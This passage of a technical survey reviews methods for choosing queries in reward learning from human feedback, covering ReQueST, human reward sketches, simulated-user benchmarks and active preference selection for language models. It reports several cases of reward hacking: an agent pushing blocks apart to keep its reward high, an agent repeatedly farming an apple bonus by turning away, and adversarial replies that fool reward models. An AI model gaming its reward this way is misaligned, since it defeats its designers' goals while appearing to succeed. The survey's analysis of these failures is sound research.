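Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks. In the simplest, the agent names handwritten digits. The training environment leaves out some digits, and the test uses the missing ones. In the second task, the agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training, close to the goal, and in the upper right corner during the test, close to the trap. The third task is Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees only images and earns reward for reaching new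 patches of road while staying off the grass.

Two baselines collected labels only on behaviour in the training environment. One acted at random, and the other tried to maximise the reward predicted so far. ReQueST did better than both on all three tasks. The difference was largest in navigation, where the baselines never learned about the trap. In the test, they hit it about three quarters of the time and almost never reached the goal. With enough labels, ReQueST's agent stopped hitting the trap and reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts. In Car Racing, its reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000.

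The navigation result shows that a system can learn about a danger without encountering it. It is weak evidence of how often this ability is needed, because the researchers placed the trap where agents confined to the training environment would hardly ever go. When the training and test conditions were the same, Reddy and colleagues found no advantage for ReQueST. In the digit test, ReQueST had information that the baselines lacked, since its generative model had learned from images of all ten digits. Some of the benefit must come from having those images rather than from how the system chose among them.

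A second comparison separates the effect of asking about imagined situations from the effect of searching for informative ones. The baseline used the same generative model as ReQueST, so it could also ask about situations outside the training environment, but it sampled them at random. ReQueST's advantage in the digit and navigation tests was mainly faster learning, and it went beyond speed only in Car Racing. Access to imagined situations therefore accounts for much of the large gap in navigation, and a designer could provide that access without any search.

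Each result comes from only three runs, each with different random choices. Three runs are enough to establish a difference as large as the one in crashes, but not to rank methods with similar scores.

The simulated user is a more serious problem. In Car Racing, it was a neural network trained on recordings of good and random driving to predict rewards. Such a network labels any image it is given, but people could not understand some of the images ReQueST generated for this task. A low λ does no harm when the user can label everything, so the best setting for a simulated user may be too low for a person.

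### When people labelled the imagined videos

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent sees a simulated 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off. In the other version, the agent must not touch two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determines the reward that an ordinary learning agent receives, so an agent that pushes them interferes with its own training.

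Contractors who were instructed to stay safe first explored the arena to record data for the dynamics model. A labeller then watched short imagined clips and drew a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. These *reward sketches* gave about 25,000 reward values. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The system found the other 200 by searching for 100 with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward, without using the uncertainty and novelty scores.

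| Work done by people | Amount | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds | 160 |
| Sketching rewards for random clips | 500 sketches | 8 |
| Sketching rewards for optimised clips | 200 sketches | 2 |

At the $8.23 an hour that *PlaylistEval* paid its crowd workers, the sketches would cost about $82 and the exploration about $1,300. So a method that saves labels can move most of the human effort to another part of the project. That effort is easier to justify if many people's reward functions can share one dynamics model, as Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. Each dynamics model also took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors.

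In the cliff arena, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent by trial and error. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. Contractors caused all the falls in ReQueST's training by making mistakes while exploring, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero. But ReQueST's agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts.

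In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent learned to push the blocks apart. This kept its reward high until the end of the run, but it hardly performed the task. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, although it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall or a touched block and repeated the whole procedure, including new sketches. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The labellers had marked the approach to the edge as bad, so the agent kept away from it without any example of a fall. This works only when the danger can be seen coming. For example, a robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until its gripper opens. For such cases, the researchers suggest making recordings with plastic cups and hoping the model generalises.

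The study gives less support to the search for informative questions. None of the comparison agents learned from random clips in both rounds, so the contribution of the 200 optimised clips is unknown. Performance also levelled off after roughly 250 of the 700 sketches. Important events can be as rare in imagined clips as in real ones, since only about ten of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. When labellers used ReQueST's original three labels instead of sketches, ten examples were too few, and the agent ate barely one apple per run.

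The labellers also had to work with poor images. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Labellers were instructed to draw a zero when they could not tell what was happening. But zero was also the correct value for a clear view with no apple in it, so the reward model received the same label for a harmless scene and an unreadable one.

Two further details weaken the claim that people can finish training such an agent before it enters the real environment. Rahtz and colleagues added a programmed bonus for eating an apple, which the agent received when the predicted reward rose and then dropped suddenly. The agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself and keeping what worked. They acknowledge that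 nobody could do this with a real robot whose mistakes are dangerous.

### Letting a person drive inside the simulator

A person who understands the task can also find informative situations. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ReQueST in Car Racing, using real labellers. A person drives inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys and deliberately makes some mistakes. The system then picks random clips from this driving, and labellers give them the same three labels used in ReQueST.

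| | ReQueST | Person drives in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the behaviour | 242 minutes of computing | 5 minutes of driving |
| Labels for the best model | 3,675 | 2,205 |
| Time to label | 102 minutes | 61 minutes |

ReQueST needed over three minutes to generate each 50-step clip. Faster computers would shorten the wait, and a labeller could do other work in the meantime. But the driven clips were also more varied, and the agents that learned from them earned more reward on average at every number of labels tested. The evidence for the difference in reward is weak (p = 0.06 for the best models, with ten test drives each), and the two agents drove on the grass about equally often. Even so, choosing clips at random from a good set of behaviours worked at least as well here as a slow search.

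Changing the question improved safety more. Kazantzidis and colleagues asked people whether each of two clips was safe before having them compare the clips, and gave answers based on safety more weight in training. Each comparison took 7.9 seconds instead of 7.1. The resulting agent drove on the grass significantly less than one trained on plain comparisons, but it also drove more cautiously, which lowered its reward.

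The study also suggests how often people cannot answer questions about imagined behaviour. Two people went through the same 600 comparisons, and both skipped 172 of them, or 29%. Some clips contained objects or movements that the simulator had got wrong, while other pairs were too hard to judge. These clips came from a person's driving, without any search for unusual images, so a system that searches for uncertainty could well produce more questions that people skip.

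### Other ways to invent questions

Liu and colleagues criticise ReQueST for requiring a label at every step, and instead ask people to compare whole imagined trajectories. Producing these trajectories takes almost no extra computation because the agent already simulates them to plan its next action. It tries many sequences of actions, keeps the best, generates variations on them and repeats. The system saves some trajectories from every round, including poor ones from the early rounds, and asks about the pairs with the highest information gain. The later rounds contain trajectories that the agent currently predicts the person wants, so if the reward model is mistaken, a question soon exposes the mistake.

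However, comparisons can make errors in the dynamics model worse. *RENEW* gives the example of a maze where the simulated agent passes through walls. Someone asked which of two runs is better may choose the one that goes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and the agent then learns to plan impossible routes. *RENEW* also asks people which run is more realistic and uses their answers to correct the dynamics model. These questions count toward the feedback budget too, but people can answer them without knowing the goal.

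Other methods change more than the agent's actions. *CRED* (2026) designs the environment along with the trajectories. If the rug fills the corridor, the cleaning robot cannot show a detour around it, but it can ask about one in a simulated corridor with a smaller rug. *PRIMT* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write programs that carry out a robot's task in various ways. It also edits steps of a trajectory, so that a preference between the original and the edited version can only come from those steps.

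For chatbots, no dynamics model is necessary, because a language model can write any reply to be tested. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, adapted the search for high predicted reward to this case. They trained a language model to write replies that one reward model scores above average and a second scores as low as possible. Over 80% of these attacks succeeded against three leading reward models. Some of the overrated replies had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

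Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data, each paired with an ordinary reply that they assumed was better. Training against the new reward model could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This required no new human labels, so nobody checked the assumption for each pair. The assumption is safest for extreme cases. In a test with a known reward function, disagreement between the two reward models correlated with quality at −0.70 for the invented replies, but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. If both reward models overrate the same kind of bad reply, nothing steers the search toward it, and a person still has to find the mistake.

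## How are these methods tested on simulated users?

Researchers usually test query methods on simulated users. For robots and games, they take a simulation or video game with a built-in reward, hide the reward from the agent, and write a program that uses it to answer the agent's queries.

Suppose a simulated robot earns reward for walking forwards. The system sends two short clips of the robot to the simulated user, which adds up the hidden reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. The robot learns from these answers, and the researchers plot its true reward against the number of queries. To compare tasks with different reward scales, they often divide this reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

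The point at which an attempt ends can also reveal information about the reward. In many simulations, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, so an agent that receives any positive reward per step can learn to stay upright without asking anyone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the answers.

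### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The same system with random queries | The benefit of choosing which questions to ask |
| The same number of queries on a fixed schedule | The benefit of choosing when to ask |
| No queries | The benefit of asking at all |
| Training on the true reward | The loss from having to learn the reward |
| A number of queries that researchers tuned by hand | The benefit of letting the system decide when to stop |

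These comparisons are only informative if everything else stays the same. Christiano and colleagues' system trained three networks, averaged their predictions to get a reward, and used their disagreement to choose queries. Comparing it only with a single network that asked at random would have mixed the benefit of averaging with that of choosing queries, so they also tested three networks with random queries. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) uses its own method of choosing queries in all the rival systems, so that the remaining differences come from the kind of feedback.

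Researchers often leave out a baseline in which the user is asked nothing, although including it can change the conclusion. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) examined standard tasks for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored recordings without acting. On many of these tasks, agents trained with every reward set to zero or another constant did at least as well as agents trained with the original rewards. If the recordings mostly show skilled behaviour, an agent can do well by imitating them, whatever the reward model has learned, so any query method would look successful on such a task.

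Asking for feedback can make an agent worse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games, first on human demonstrations and then on up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated user. Adding comparisons gave better results than imitation alone in eight games. In the ninth, *Private Eye*, it made the agent much worse unless the system also generated labels from the demonstrations.

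Training on the true reward is a useful reference point, but training on a learned reward can work better. With 1,400 simulated answers, Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success, which made the task easier to learn.

### How to read "labels saved" from two curves

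Researchers measure how many labels a method saves by picking a target score and comparing how many labels each system needs to reach it. The number saved depends on the target, as these invented results show. Each score is a percentage of the reward that a system earns when it is trained on the true reward.

| Labels | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
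| Chosen queries | 40% | 75% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

Choosing queries saves no labels at a target of 40%, half of them at 75%, and three quarters at 90%. At 91%, the saving can't be calculated because the random baseline never reaches that target.

Savings are also sensitive to chance where the curves are nearly flat. If bad luck lowered the score for 400 chosen queries from 90% to 89%, the system would first reach 90% at 800 labels in the table. That one-point change would cut the saving from three quarters to half. Comparing scores at the same number of labels avoids this problem, but the gap still depends on which number is used. In the example, it is 15 points at 400 labels and 1 point at 1,600.

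Counting labels also assumes that every query takes the same effort to answer. Christiano and colleagues found that their system learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips, and that beyond a certain length, the time people needed grew roughly in proportion to clip length. A method that shows longer clips can therefore use fewer labels without saving people time. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several simulated users with different preferences, the amount of behaviour in each query made a much larger difference than selecting uncertain pairs. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed gave only a modest gain over random pairs.

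### People and programs on the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues' study popularized this test design and remains unusual for using both people and simulated users on the same tasks. Its agents learned eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Contractors compared clips lasting one to two seconds, took three to five seconds per answer, and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task.

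The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring diminishing returns. That conclusion was reasonable for judgements that take a few seconds, but it does not apply when experts need ten minutes for each answer.

The simulated user never made mistakes. With 700 of its answers, the robots nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks. The Atari results varied more:

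- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to the true reward.
- In *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, agents eventually came close but learned more slowly.
- In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, agents improved a great deal but never caught up.

On most of the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated answers to equally efficient. On most of the games, they did about as well as simulated answers or slightly worse, and often matched a simulated user that gave 40% fewer labels. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

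In two tasks, feedback from people worked better than feedback from the simulated user. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", which turned out to be helpful guidance. In the driving game *Enduro*, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game rewarded only successful passes. A simulated user that answers from the hidden reward cannot give this kind of help, so testing with one does not always overstate what people can teach.

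The comparison between people and programs is approximate because each human result comes from a single run. On two of the robot tasks, one of the authors gave the answers.

The full system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which its three networks disagreed most. The test comparing this method with random queries used only simulated answers, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game. In some tasks, the agent did worse when pairs were selected by disagreement than when they were selected at random. The researchers described their disagreement score as a crude approximation. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues went back to random queries because selecting by disagreement had brought no improvement and had slowed training.

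The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the system asked them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally forever.

Each Atari result was an average of only three runs, as was each ReQueST result. If two methods are equally good, there is a 10% chance that all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other. Across seven games, the chance of this happening at least once is about 52%. With ten runs of each method, it would almost never happen by chance.

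### Simulated users that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark whose simulated users have some human failings. Their basic formula is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions:

P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (R(B) − R(A)))),

where R = Σ γ^(H−t) × rₜ, summed over the steps t = 1 to H of a clip.

Here rₜ is the true reward at step t, and β is again the reliability coefficient. The factor γ controls how much weight the user gives to earlier parts of the clip. Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time to get six types of user.

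| Type | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Follows the formula with β = 1 and γ = 1 |
| Mistaken | Works out the right answer but gives the opposite one 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Indifferent | Calls two clips equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Picks the higher total with γ = 0.9, which favours recent steps |

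The noisy user picks the worse clip 12% of the time when the two clips differ by 2 points, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken user picks the worse clip 10% of the time in both cases. The short-sighted user gives 65% of the weight to the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip. The skipping and indifferent users use a threshold equal to a tenth of what the current agent earns in an average clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves.

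Lee and colleagues tested two learning systems on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. One was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, first explores without any reward so that its early questions cover varied behaviour. It also rescores all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. The team ran each test ten times and averaged the middle half of the results, so that one very good or bad run had little influence. PEBBLE did better on most tasks.

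One experiment compared ways of choosing queries using PEBBLE on Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot. Asking about the pairs whose answers were most uncertain worked better than asking at random, whether the system measured uncertainty by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of a single network's prediction. *Coverage* sampling, which picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, did no better than random and took longer.

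The pairs the agent was unsure about often had similar rewards, so the indifferent user called more of them equal. The agent still learned more from these questions than from random ones, which got more decisive answers. On Quadruped, answers from the indifferent and skipping users were more useful than perfect answers. An "equal" from a simulated user means the two rewards are within a known distance of each other, but a person may answer "equal" because they weren't paying attention.

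Wrong answers hurt performance more than most of the design choices improved it. Both systems often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken users. Asking more questions early or late in training, instead of spreading them evenly, didn't help much on most tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried *label smoothing*, which trains the reward model as if each answer were slightly uncertain, but it barely helped with the mistaken user.

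Wrong answers may be so damaging partly because of how the reward model learns. If it correctly predicts that one clip is better by 5 points, a right answer adds 0.007 to its training penalty and a wrong answer adds 5. A single mistake about an obvious case can therefore change the model a lot. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the noisy user also caused problems and rarely makes such mistakes.

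These results are stronger evidence for choosing queries by uncertainty than those of the 2017 study. However, the comparison of query methods covers only one robot and one learning system, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effect of such choices varies between tasks.

### Sixty questions on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared chosen queries with random ones for five ways of representing a neural network's uncertainty. Their own method finds 200 directions in which the network's weights vary during a short training run, then tracks uncertainty only along those directions instead of for every weight. After each answer, it updates its estimate with an extended Kalman filter, a technique common in robotics and signal processing. It can then quickly draw 100 plausible reward models and use them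 to calculate the information gain of each possible query.

The tests covered 12 sets of recordings, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each system started with 8 answers and asked 60 more questions, chosen from 150,000 possible pairs. The simulated user followed the Bradley-Terry model and gave a wrong answer about 5% to 15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik measured how well the reward model predicted 3,000 other answers as it learned. They averaged this over the whole run so that they didn't have to pick a target. They ran every test with 12 random seeds. The table shows how much better each system did when it chose questions by information gain instead of at random.

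| How the system represented uncertainty | Gain from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| A bell curve around the best weights (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the weights of the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Switching off random parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing the questions helped three of the five systems. The authors' own method gained too little to rule out chance, and they conclude that it did about as well with random questions. It scored 0.05 higher than the five networks when both used chosen questions, so even with random questions it would have been about 0.04 ahead of the five networks with chosen ones. In this comparison, a better way of learning from the answers raised the score more than better questions did.

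The result also depends on the acquisition function. When the systems chose questions by disagreement or entropy, neither of the two best systems did better than its random version. For Zhou and Biyik's method with disagreement, much of this result came from one of the pen tasks and a large maze, where choosing questions by disagreement did far worse than choosing them at random. Shin and colleagues, by contrast, found that disagreement among several networks worked best of the methods they tested. No acquisition function performed best in all these studies.

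More accurate reward models did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the learned rewards, the agents performed similarly whichever method was used, and about as well as agents trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Following Shin and colleagues, they also trained agents with every reward set to zero. These did worse on most tasks, which suggests that the reward mattered there. Perhaps the methods gave similar results because even the less accurate reward models were good enough for these tasks.

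Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with existing answers from crowd workers. No system predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the workers wanting different things, while the method assumes a single set of preferences.

Another possible explanation is that people make different mistakes from the simulated user, which followed the same formula that the systems used to learn from answers and to calculate information gain. Sharing a formula in this way is common in the field, and it favours chosen questions over random ones because only the chosen ones depend on predicting the answers. A test with many answers from one person could help separate the two explanations, since it would remove any disagreement between people.

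### Asking while the robot is working

In the experiments described so far, the system asks its questions during training. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) tested a robot that asks while it is doing the task. At each step, it can ask which of two actions the user prefers, for example slowing down or changing lanes to overtake. It asks only when the expected value of the answer exceeds a threshold.

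Myers and colleagues compared this rule with two baselines. The random baseline asked with a fixed probability at each step, and the uncertainty baseline asked when its estimate of its best action's value was very uncertain. When the actions came from a short list, both asked about the two actions that looked best. Myers and colleagues tuned all three methods to ask a similar number of questions, and also varied the settings to plot each method's score against the number of questions it asked. The new rule did better than both baselines in simulated driving and block pushing, and generally did better in three grid worlds.

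In the grid worlds, the uncertainty baseline did significantly worse than random. The agent was unsure where its goal was, but it expected to reach the goal from almost anywhere, so its estimate of its future reward was fairly certain. It could therefore get stuck in a place where it needed to ask but never would, whereas the random baseline always asked eventually.

Myers and colleagues then had 22 people use the driving simulation. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

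| Average result | New rule | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

People rated the new rule significantly higher than the random baseline on all five of the study's rating questions, but significantly higher than the uncertainty baseline only on whether it asked at important points. The uncertainty baseline mostly repeated itself, so it might have been a stronger baseline if it had been barred from asking the same question twice in a row. The random baseline differed from the new rule in both when it asked and which actions it asked about, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from timing.

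### The answers that nobody counts

Researchers usually report how many answers the final version of a system needed, but not how many they used to choose its settings. Lee and colleagues tuned every system separately for each task. Zhou and Biyik found that their method was sensitive to all three of its noise settings, and that poor values could make the reward model overfit or learn almost nothing.

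Trying three values for each of these settings would take 27 runs. At 68 answers per run, that is 1,836 answers to tune a system that then needs only 68. Someone training a system for a real person would have to collect these answers or hope that settings from another task still work. The random baseline needs fewer answers for tuning because it can reuse one set for all 27 runs, while a system that chooses its own questions will ask different ones under each setting.

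Checking the result also requires answers. At five seconds per answer, a person could give the 68 training answers in under six minutes, but would need more than four hours to give the 3,000 that Zhou and Biyik used to measure accuracy.

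## Does choosing comparisons beat random choice for language models?

A language model can write dozens of replies to one prompt in seconds, so there are far more possible comparisons than people could label. Choosing comparisons carefully should save many labels. Three studies tested this in 2026 and reached different conclusions. In one, a system matched the usual method with a tenth of the labels. In another, some ways of choosing pairs did much better than random choice and others did worse. The third found no reliable benefit.

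The results depend partly on what the labels train. In the RLHF loop, they train a reward model, which then scores new replies. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips this step and adjusts the language model itself, so that the preferred reply in each pair becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The language model's own probabilities then imply a reward for every reply:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability of the reply now / probability before training),

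where β is a setting that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. If training has made a reply eight times as likely and β is 0.1, the implicit reward is about 0.21. DPO fits these rewards to the labels using the Bradley-Terry model.

### Early methods

Zhao and Jun credit Mehta and colleagues with one of the first formal treatments of active learning for RLHF, in 2023. Mehta and colleagues model the problem as a *contextual dueling bandit*, in which the system receives a prompt, picks two replies and learns which the person prefers. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues used double Thompson sampling, which picks each reply with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Their system needed far fewer labels than one that did not tailor its queries.

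Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a rule for choosing which comparisons to label in DPO. The system first keeps the prompts with the highest *entropy*, where the language model spreads its probability over many different replies. It then writes two replies to each prompt and requests labels for the pairs whose replies differ most in implicit reward.

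This may seem backwards, because the model is most confident about those pairs. The reason is that DPO gives each label a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(implicit reward of the preferred reply − implicit reward of the rejected reply)).

If the model rates both replies equally, the weight is 0.5. If it rates one 3 points higher, the weight is 0.05 when the judge agrees and 0.95 when the judge disagrees. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find the pairs where the model is confidently wrong, because these change it most. But if the model is wrong on about 20% of pairs with a 3-point gap, their average weight is only 0.23. The average exceeds the 0.5 of a tie only if the model is wrong on more than half of them, so choosing pairs with large gaps makes most sense early in training.

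The rule raised the win rate by 1% to 6% on average compared with random choice, with GPT-4 as the judge and language models of about a billion parameters. Later papers sometimes test a different rule under the same name. *CoAct* (2026) lists the rule as a baseline, but its version selects the pairs with the smallest difference in implicit reward, whereas Muldrew and colleagues selected those with the largest.

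### Letting the model answer the easy questions

A system can also save labels by answering some questions itself. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, first proved a bound for a simplified version of this idea. For each prompt, the algorithm picks a reply at random and finds the reply that could plausibly beat it by the most. It asks a question about that prompt only if its estimate of the difference between them is too uncertain. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows no faster than

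d² / Δ²,

where d is the number of features in the reward function and Δ is the smallest difference in reward, across all prompts, between the best reply and any worse one.

This bound resembles Kong and Yang's, although their Δ measured how reliably a person answers. The number of questions does not grow with the number of prompts, so the system eventually stops asking. It also does not grow with the number of possible replies, which is enormous for a language model. But the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the designer must know Δ or search for a value that works. Δ may be tiny for a chatbot, because two wordings of a reply can be almost equally good, and halving Δ quadruples the bound.

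This proof does not cover the method that Ji and colleagues tested on a language model. The method goes through UltraFeedback, a public set of 62,000 comparisons that an AI judge had already labelled. If the difference in implicit reward between two replies is large, the model trains on its own prediction of which is better. Otherwise, it uses the judge's label. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters.

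| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO on all comparisons | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Skip the pairs the model is confident about | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| Train on the model's own answers to those pairs | 32,000 | 59.01 |

The new method used about half as many labels as full DPO and did slightly better. But DPO stopped after 35,700 labels did almost as well as full DPO, so most of the saving did not require choosing which pairs to ask about. When the system skipped the easy pairs instead of labeling them itself, it did no better than DPO stopped early. The gain therefore came from training on the model's own labels, not from asking better questions.

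The gain also depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The new method scored 45.5 on it, compared with 41.9 for full DPO. On the other five benchmarks, full DPO averaged 0.3 points higher.

### A tenfold saving, mostly unexplained

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger reduction in the feedback needed than the twofold to fivefold gains in the earlier studies they review. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, using up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, maths and other subjects. Their simulated user was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored the two replies in each comparison, then picked one at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model.

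They compared four systems:

| System | Who writes the replies | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random replies |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random replies |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Two random replies out of 16 |
| Online with chosen pairs | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The pair out of 16 with the most uncertain outcome |

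The last system measured uncertainty with 100 small networks that shared most of one reward model. It picked the pair for which the networks' predictions of the user's choice varied most, a form of ensemble disagreement. The researchers measured performance on 1,000 new prompts as the average probability that the simulated user would prefer the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

The online system with chosen pairs needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline system's performance at 200,000. This tenfold saving combines the benefits of training online and choosing pairs. An online system gets labels on its current replies, while the offline system keeps getting labels on replies from an earlier, weaker model. Comparing the two online systems isolates the benefit of choosing pairs. The one with chosen pairs did better, but Asghari and colleagues show the difference only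 as a gap between two curves and do not say how many labels choosing pairs saved.

Earlier online systems improved for a while and then became much worse. The training signal for a reply was its predicted chance of beating the other reply, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the decline.

In one example from the study, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among 16 replies, the pair with the most predictable outcome was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the least predictable outcome was "positive" and "Neutral." A label for the first pair could only reveal a preference about wording. Choosing pairs can help because random choice will often select pairs like the first when most of the 16 replies agree.

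The paper also projects a thousandfold saving: a million labels for the new system would be worth a billion for the offline one. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each system. The experiments stopped at about 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. It is also sensitive to b. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new system as for the offline one. If the offline system's b were 10% higher and the saving at 20,000 labels stayed the same, the projected saving would fall to about 460-fold.

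The same simulated user both labelled the training pairs and scored the results. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the model they trained, so that its choices would be complex, as people's are. That makes the learning task more realistic, but a system can still raise its score by copying the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator overrates confident-sounding replies, for example, a system that learns this quickly will get a higher win rate without becoming more useful.

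### Choosing pairs with a large difference in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing pairs of replies. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters generated replies. A selector estimated each reply's reward and its margin of error, then picked two replies for an AI judge to score. The selector learned from the new labels after every 64 prompts.

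The rules can pick very different pairs. Suppose the selector estimates the rewards of four replies as follows:

| Reply | Estimated reward |
|---|---|
| A | 3 ± 0.5 |
| B | 2.8 ± 0.5 |
| C | −1 ± 0.5 |
| D | 0 ± 2 |

*InfoMax* picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, which here is C and D, because the chance that D beats C could be anywhere from 18% to 97%. Double Thompson sampling draws a random value from each reply's range, picks the reply with the highest value, and repeats this to find a second reply. Here it always picks A and B. *DeltaUCB*, one of two new rules in the paper, picks the pair in which one reply could beat the other by the most. Here that is A and D, whose difference could be as large as 5.5. The other new rule, *DRTS*, also draws random values, but it pairs the reply with the highest value in one draw with the reply with the lowest value in another.

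Melikidze and colleagues used each set of labelled pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table shows the gains over the untrained versions on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model's score is an average over four benchmarks. The judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the quality gap is the average difference between the scores of the two replies in a pair.

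| How the pair was picked | Quality gap | Gain for language model | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two promising replies (double Thompson sampling) | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A promising reply and its toughest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Large expected gap (DRTS) | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
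| Large possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

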